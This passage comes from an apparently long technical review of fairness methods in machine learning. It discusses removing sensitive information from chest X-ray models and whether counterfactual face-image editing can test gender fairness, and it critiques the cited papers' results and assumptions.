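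Other comparisons are also doubtful. The paper gives Stride-Net's accuracy for the CheXpert race test as 90.3% in one table and 87.5% in another. ResNet-18's accuracy, 89.8%, falls between the two, so it is unclear which model was more accurate. The paper also describes one competitor, UBAIA, as a method for reducing underdiagnosis, but according to Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, the study it cites for UBAIA examined bias in ordinary classifiers.

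### Whether the results conflict

Rashid and colleagues tested Stride-Net under conditions similar to those in the proof. They randomly split each dataset into 80% for training and 20% for testing, so both parts should follow the same distribution. But their results don't contradict the proof.

The proof concerns codes that are fully independent of the sensitive attribute, which would force demographic parity. Stride-Net did not test whether race or gender could be predicted from its trained code, so the code may not be independent of them. It also measured accuracy and true-positive rates, which a perfect classifier would equalise across groups even if a disease were more common in one of them. A model can therefore score better on these measures by making fewer mistakes, without removing any sensitive information.

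Third, Stride-Net does more than remove sensitive information. It also aligns patches with the diagnosis, which raised accuracy on MIMIC-CXR from 77.2% to 78.4% in the race test without the mask or adversary. Rashid and colleagues then added the mask and adversary together, so we can't tell from their results whether removal contributed anything.

*Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) probes the code its model learns. The model has separate disease and demographic codes. Training reduces the correlation between the two among patients with the same diagnosis, and makes the disease codes of similar patients from different groups more alike. Across four CheXpert tasks and eight groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity, the average equalized odds gap fell from 15.4 to 10.9 percentage points, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.838 to 0.834.

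However, most of the sensitive information remained. A probe's accuracy at predicting sex fell only from 86.2% to 82.5%, and its accuracy for age and ethnicity fell by about 3 points each. The paper's new measure, which compares how patients are arranged overall in the disease code and in a demographic code, improved by 59%, a much more favourable result than the probes showed.

Parikh and colleagues suggest that incomplete removal may explain the benefits in such studies, and they cite Stride-Net as an example. Their own X-ray experiments support this idea. They deleted half the positive images of women from both the training and test data, and trained models to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). They then used Fair Normalizing Flows to remove information about sex, either across all patients or only among patients with the same diagnosis. The last column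 shows how much the average error in the risk estimates differed between men and women.

| Disease | Removal | AUC for disease | Best probe's AUC for sex | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Difference in risk error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | None | 0.839 | 0.978 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.013 |
| Edema | All patients, moderate | 0.835 | 0.631 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| Edema | All patients, strong | 0.830 | 0.623 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.101 |
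| Edema | Same diagnosis, strong | 0.834 | 0.596 | 0.054 | 0.016 | 0.072 |
| Cardiomegaly | None | 0.848 | 0.978 | 0.130 | 0.092 | 0.013 |
| Cardiomegaly | All patients, moderate | 0.845 | 0.650 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.044 |
| Cardiomegaly | All patients, strong | 0.840 | 0.644 | 0.005 | 0.051 | 0.070 |
| Cardiomegaly | Same diagnosis, strong | 0.844 | 0.617 | 0.036 | 0.014 | 0.052 |

Moderate removal across all patients nearly eliminated the equalized odds gap with almost no loss in AUC. Stronger removal closed the parity gap but widened the equalized odds gap again. The probes' results were nearly the same in both settings, so leakage was a poor guide to which setting treated the sexes more equally.

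The losses in AUC were small partly because the diseases were only 8 to 10 percentage points more common in men, even after the deletions. The loss was much larger in the altered Dutch census data, where the positive rates of the two groups differed by 42 points.

Removal also made the risk estimates less reliable. With strong removal across all patients, the average estimated risk of edema was about the same for men and women, although edema was 10 percentage points more common among the men in these data. A doctor who used these estimates would underestimate men's risk relative to women's.

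Removing the attribute only among patients with the same diagnosis avoids much of the conflict, because it allows disease rates to differ between groups. Perfect removal of this kind guarantees equal error rates across groups and still allows a perfect classifier. But it can hide differences that matter for treatment. If women with edema tend to have milder cases than men with edema, making the two groups' codes look alike gives the same code to patients whose disease differs in severity.

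## Counterfactual face images that should change gender and nothing else

Measures such as the parity gap compare a group of women with a group of men, whereas counterfactual fairness compares each person with a hypothetical version of the same person. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction as fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. To test this on photographs, researchers need a picture of the hypothetical person, which requires a generator that can change gender without also changing the attributes correlated with it.

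### What should change along with gender

For a person with features x and sensitive attribute a, the definition requires that

P(prediction if the attribute were a, given x and a) = P(prediction if the attribute were a′, given x and a)

for every possible prediction and every other value a′. The right-hand side requires a causal model, which is a set of equations that give each feature as a function of its causes and some unobserved background factors. The calculation has three steps: infer the person's background factors from their features, change the sensitive attribute, and recompute everything that depends on it.

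Kusner and colleagues use the example of an insurer that knows who drives a red car. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one group also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's liking for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to that group. A member with a liking of 3 has an aggressiveness of 2, so the same driver outside the group would have a liking of 2. An insurer that prices by liking alone would charge the member more than the same driver outside the group, which is unfair by this definition. An insurer that also knows the driver's group can subtract the 1 and price by aggressiveness, which is the same in both cases.

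A prediction is counterfactually fair if it is based only on variables that the sensitive attribute does not cause. When the attribute changes in a counterfactual image, the features it causes should change too. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) assumes that gender and age both affect beards and baldness, so turning an elderly woman into a man should also make baldness more likely. Hair colour, makeup and expression should stay the same unless the causal model includes gender as a cause of them.

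An entangled generator can't change one attribute of a face without changing others. When *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder* (2020) used a competing VAE to add a moustache to a face, the person's gender changed too. Changing gender with CAD-VAE also added makeup.

### Correcting a direction in a generator's latent space

In *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020) tried to correct for such correlations without retraining the generator. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Their generator turns 512 random numbers, called a latent vector, into a face.

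They generated 10,000 faces and labelled them with ordinary attribute classifiers. For each attribute, they then fitted a linear classifier to the latent vectors, which gave a direction w and a score, w·z + b, for each vector z. Moving z along the direction for glasses added glasses but also a hat, because people in the training photographs often wore both.

If the latent numbers are independent and equally spread out, the correlation between two attributes' scores equals w_g·w_t, the dot product of their directions (each of length 1). So if a generator reproduces a correlation between two attributes, their directions are not at right angles, and moving along one changes the score for the other.

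Ramaswamy and colleagues wanted a second vector z′ with the opposite score for gender and the same score for the target. Their solution removes the part of the gender direction that overlaps with the target direction:

z′ = z − 2 × (w_g·z + b_g) / (1 − (w_g·w_t)²) × (w_g − (w_g·w_t) w_t).

Suppose there are two latent numbers, with w_t = (1, 0), w_g = (0.6, 0.8) and both constants b equal to zero. The vector (1, 1) has a target score of 1 and a gender score of 1.4. Moving straight along w_g until the gender score is −1.4 gives (−0.68, −1.24), which also reverses the sign of the target score, to −0.68. The corrected formula gives (1, −2.5), which has a gender score of −1.4 and keeps the target score at 1.

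The corrected move is longer, here 3.5 units instead of 2.8. If the dot product were 0.95, the corrected move would be 3.2 times as long as the uncorrected one and might end far from the vectors that produce realistic faces.

The researchers generated 160,000 pairs of faces for each target attribute, gave both faces in a pair the same target label, and added them to the real training photographs. Across 14 CelebA attributes whose labels did not seem to depend on gender, the average equal opportunity gap fell from 16.7 to 13.9 percentage points, and average precision fell from 83.9 to 83.0. The margin of error on each gap was about 5 points, so this is modest evidence at best that the pairs reduced the gap. Adding only the unedited face from each pair made the gap larger than adding no generated faces, so any benefit came from the edits rather than from the extra images.

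The method worked best when the target was weakly or moderately correlated with gender. For the most skewed attributes, its gap was 23.9 points, compared with 14.9 for a method that trains a separate classifier for each gender. Long moves in latent space may contribute to the larger gap.

Some labels also meant different things for women and men. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that some men labelled "Young" looked older than women without that label. Fitting a separate target direction for each gender reduced the gap for such attributes from 21.4 to 17.2 points on validation data.

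The formula keeps only the chosen target fixed, so the pairs are not true counterfactuals. If the target is smiling, an edit to gender may also change hair, makeup and age. These extra changes do little harm when training a smile classifier, but they would invalidate a test of counterfactual fairness, because no one could tell which change had altered the prediction.

### Checking an image that has no original

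No one can photograph the same person with a different gender, so counterfactual images have no ground truth, as *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) notes. Researchers check other properties instead. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) measures how well an editing model reproduces the photograph when no attribute is changed (composition), whether changing an attribute and then changing it back restores the photograph (reversibility), and whether a classifier detects the new attribute (effectiveness).

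An image editor can pass all three tests and still change more than gender. Suppose it removes makeup whenever it turns a woman into a man, and restores the makeup when it reverses the edit. It would score perfectly on composition and reversibility, and the makeup change would raise its effectiveness score if the classifier uses makeup to predict gender. Rasal and colleagues also measure the overall similarity between the edited image and the original, but this doesn't show which features changed.

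Newer editors make more realistic images but still involve a trade-off. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, from November 2026, compared editors on four CelebA attributes: youth, gender, beards and baldness. Editors that first work backwards from the photograph to a latent vector, a step called inversion, made the requested change more reliably, but editors that skip this step preserved the person's identity better. Only two methods, one of them *Causal-Adapter* (2025), scored above 0.4 out of 1 for effectiveness on every attribute. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) found that standard editors often alter clothing or the background when they should change only a smile, eye colour or hair.

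### Test images checked by people

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2024), Jung, Yu and colleagues had people check the edits. They reposted a version of the study in July 2026, but the results date from 2024.

InstructPix2Pix, an image editor that follows written instructions such as "turn the woman into a man", produced the counterfactual images. It edited 720 test photographs from CelebA, with blond hair as the target, and 632 from LFW, another set of face photographs, with smiling as the target. The sensitive attribute was sex, defined by visible physical traits.

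Five annotators then judged each pair of images. Their guidelines listed nine traits that could change: facial hair, Adam's apple, skin texture, jawline, chin, brow ridge, cheekbones, lips and hairline. The researchers added makeup to the list because the editor tended to remove it from women, and they did not want to reject images for that alone. Pairs needed at least three votes to stay in the dataset, and only 230 CelebA pairs and 144 LFW pairs got enough. On CelebA, 80% of the edits of men failed, compared with 57% of the edits of women.

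Five other annotators checked the surviving images. By majority vote, sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. On average, blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in 96.0% of the CelebA pairs and 93.8% of the LFW pairs. This second check did not cover hair length, age or makeup.

### Fair to each person, unfair between groups

Research on tabular data had suggested that a counterfactually fair classifier would also be fair across groups. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argued that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, although *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes that the two are equivalent. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) showed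 that the link between counterfactual and group fairness depends on how the data are generated.

To test the link on images, Jung and colleagues measured counterfactual disparity, the share of image pairs for which the classifier's predictions differ. They also measured the equalized odds gap on the original test photographs. The table shows both in percentage points, with a range for each group of methods.

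| Training method | CelebA accuracy | Counterfactual disparity | Equalized odds gap | LFW accuracy | Counterfactual disparity | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3 | 47.1 | 90.9% | 18.1 | 7.7 |
| Adding counterfactual images | 95.4% | 4.7 | 44.7 | 90.3% | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.1% | 2.5 | 51.0 | 89.8% | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| SenSeI | 95.3% | 8.0 | 52.3 | 87.8% | 16.1 | 9.2 |
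| LASSI | 91.1% | 9.7 | 31.8 | – | – | – |
| Five group-fairness methods | 94.4–95.4% | 4.6–9.1 | 19.0–43.0 | 90.4–90.9% | 15.8–18.7 | 2.2–7.0 |
| Ten combinations of both kinds | 93.8–95.2% | 2.4–9.3 | 14.4–51.6 | 88.7–91.2% | 6.1–19.4 | 1.9–6.8 |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | 93.1% | 4.4 | 13.2 | 89.3% | 7.9 | 1.9 |

Counterfactual pairing penalises any difference between a classifier's internal representations of the original and edited images. It cut disparity on CelebA by three-quarters, but the equalized odds gap was 3.9 points larger than with ordinary training. This increase could be chance, since the gap under ordinary training had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across training runs.

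SenSeI and LASSI are methods for treating similar individuals similarly. SenSeI did not narrow the equalized odds gap on either dataset. LASSI narrowed it on CelebA but lost the most accuracy.

Jung and colleagues conclude that group-fairness methods have little effect on counterfactual disparity. This is true on LFW, but on CelebA the best of these methods reduced disparity from 10.3 to 4.6. Small differences in disparity mean little, because 1 point on CelebA is only about two pairs of images.

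Low disparity, like a small parity gap, doesn't mean predictions are right. On the edited CelebA images, the classifier trained with counterfactual pairing was 75.2% accurate, compared with 77.2% for the ordinary classifier.

### Correlated with gender but not caused by it

Jung and colleagues attribute the mismatch to proxies that sex does not cause, such as hair length. An edit that changes only sex leaves hair length unchanged, so the test can't detect whether the classifier relies on it.

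Suppose 90% of blond women and 10% of blond men in a dataset have long hair, and a classifier predicts "blond" for everyone with long hair and no one else. Changing a person's jawline and facial hair never changes the prediction, so the classifier is counterfactually fair. But it recognises 90% of the blond women and only 10% of the blond men, a gap of 80 percentage points.

Their theorem limits how large this gap can be. For a counterfactually fair classifier,

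equalized odds gap ≤ average of (largest change in the probability of a prediction when only the correlated feature changes).

The average covers all the ways the target can appear in an image. The limit is 100 points in the example and zero for a classifier that ignores hair length. The theorem implies that a classifier sensitive to hair length can have a large gap, but not that it must.

The proof assumes that the target looks the same in women and men who have it, which rules out the presentation disparities that occur in medical images. The paper also assumes that no open causal path connects sex to the target. This second assumption can't be true of blond hair in CelebA, where most blond people are women, but the main steps of the proof don't seem to need it.

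To test the explanation, the researchers marked the hair in 160 CelebA photographs and used another editor to lengthen or shorten it. These edits changed 15.3% of the ordinary classifier's predictions and 20.4% of those from the classifier trained with counterfactual pairing, a difference of about eight photographs. The researchers suggest that when training removes one easy clue, a classifier relies more on the others.

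### Averaging a teacher's answers

Their remedy, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CKD), trains a new classifier, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. The teacher processes both the original image and the edited one, and the average of its two representations becomes the goal for both:

goal = ½ × [teacher(original) + teacher(edited)].

If the teacher scores a woman 3 for blond hair and her male counterpart 1, the student learns to score both 2. The student's scores should then not depend on sex, and should depend no more on hair length than the teacher's did. The full method adds the counterfactual pairing penalty.

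CKD used an ordinary classifier as its teacher because that classifier relied less on hair length than one trained with counterfactual pairing. CKD reduced the equalized odds gap on CelebA from 47.1 to 13.2 points, and only 10.9% of its predictions changed when hair length changed. With a teacher trained by counterfactual pairing, the gap was 34.5 points, which supports the explanation based on hair length.

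CKD's lead over other methods is small, though. MFD, a group-fairness method, makes the representations of women and men similar. When the researchers added edited images to its training data, MFD had a gap of 14.4 points and a disparity of 3.9 on CelebA, with slightly higher accuracy than CKD. The difference between the gaps for MFD and CKD is well within the variation between training runs.

The same editor also produced both the training and the test counterfactuals, with the same instructions. A classifier could therefore lower its disparity by learning to ignore the editor's unintended changes, such as removing makeup. Testing with a different editor would show how much of the improvement doesn't depend on the original one.

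### Scoring counterfactuals when factors share a cause

The face experiments measure how a classifier responds to edited images. *On Causally Disentangled Representations* (Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian, 2022) instead tries to score the generator's latent code when its factors are confounded, meaning that a common cause makes them correlated although neither affects the other. Changing one confounded factor should not change the other, however strongly they are correlated in the data.

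The CANDLE dataset contains 12,546 rendered images of simple objects in realistic scenes. Six factors vary, including the object, its size and the background. The rules for placing objects create correlations, for instance by keeping very large objects out of indoor scenes. The scene's natural light also interacts with an added lamp in ways the labels do not record.

Their first score, unconfoundedness (UC), measures whether different factors use different dimensions:

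UC = 1 − average over pairs of factors of (dimensions both use / dimensions either uses).

If gender uses dimensions 1 and 2 and hair length uses dimensions 2 and 3, they share one of the three dimensions, so UC is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

The second score, counterfactual generativeness (CG), measures what happens to the image. The researchers change the dimensions assigned to a factor, decode the result, and record how much a classifier's confidence in the factor's original value changes. They then do the same with all the other dimensions:

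CG = average over factors of | effect of the factor's own dimensions − effect of all other dimensions |.

Suppose changing the dimensions for shape lowers the classifier's confidence that an object is a cone by 0.8, and changing the other dimensions lowers it by 0.3. The score for shape is the difference, 0.5, and a perfect code scores 1. But the formula as printed uses the absolute difference, so a code with the two effects swapped would also score 0.5, even though the wrong dimensions mostly control the shape.

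On CANDLE, nine versions of VAE-based methods scored 0.11 to 0.27 on UC and 0.21 to 0.28 on CG when each factor was assigned five dimensions. A partly supervised FactorVAE scored best on both. It was also given each object's location, so that training put more weight on reconstructing the objects. Using five dimensions per factor may itself lower UC, because the six factors would need 30 dimensions to avoid overlap.

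The CG scores don't show how much harm confounding does, because they were even lower (0.04 to 0.19 with one dimension per factor) on ordinary dSprites, where the factors are independent. The paper attributes much of the CG score on CANDLE to the background. The models reconstructed the background well but often lost the object in front of it.

Applying CG to faces would also require a gender classifier. If that classifier relied on hair length, an editor that lengthened a man's hair when changing him into a woman would get a better gender score.

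### What counts as part of gender

All of these scores depend on which features count as part of gender, and researchers have chosen differently. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals* lets baldness change with gender. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) treats hair colour as separate from gender. In its CelebA sample, about 7% of the men and 49% of the women are blond, and the rest have brown hair. The goal is to generate images in which 30% of each group is blond, matching the overall rate. Jung and colleagues let makeup change because their image editor kept changing it.

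Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the whole approach. A causal model treats sex as a trait that exists on its own and causes other traits, which a researcher can change separately. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex means as a social status. They compare this to religion, where believing in the Pope's authority is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, not an effect of being Catholic. On this view, if a culture treats long hair and makeup as part of being a woman, a picture that changes gender but not hair or makeup replaces the social category with a few physical traits instead of isolating gender.

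Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, make the related argument that imagining the same person with a different race usually assumes that race is a biological trait, a view they reject. Kusner and colleagues had already answered this kind of objection by arguing that experiments can change one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart respond that people do not agree on what that perception consists of. Kusner and colleagues' reply is stronger for photographs than for people's lives, because an image classifier receives only a person's appearance. But a researcher still has to choose which parts of that appearance to change.

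Another option is to avoid editing the social category. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) declined to edit CelebA's "Male" attribute because doing so would treat gender as binary and reinforce narrow ideas of how women and men should look. Instead, they edited visible features such as beards and makeup one at a time and measured how each edit affected a smile classifier. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) also proposes fairness criteria that don't require changing a protected characteristic. Testing features separately makes the results easier to interpret, but someone still has to decide which effects count as gender discrimination.

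Whether hair length counts as part of gender can change whether a classifier is judged fair. The classifier trained with counterfactual pairing changed 2.5% of its CelebA predictions when the editor changed sex, and 20.4% when only hair length changed. People who consider hair length separate from gender could call it almost counterfactually fair. But if they thought long hair was part of being seen as a woman, they would want the edit to change both, and would probably find the classifier much less fair.
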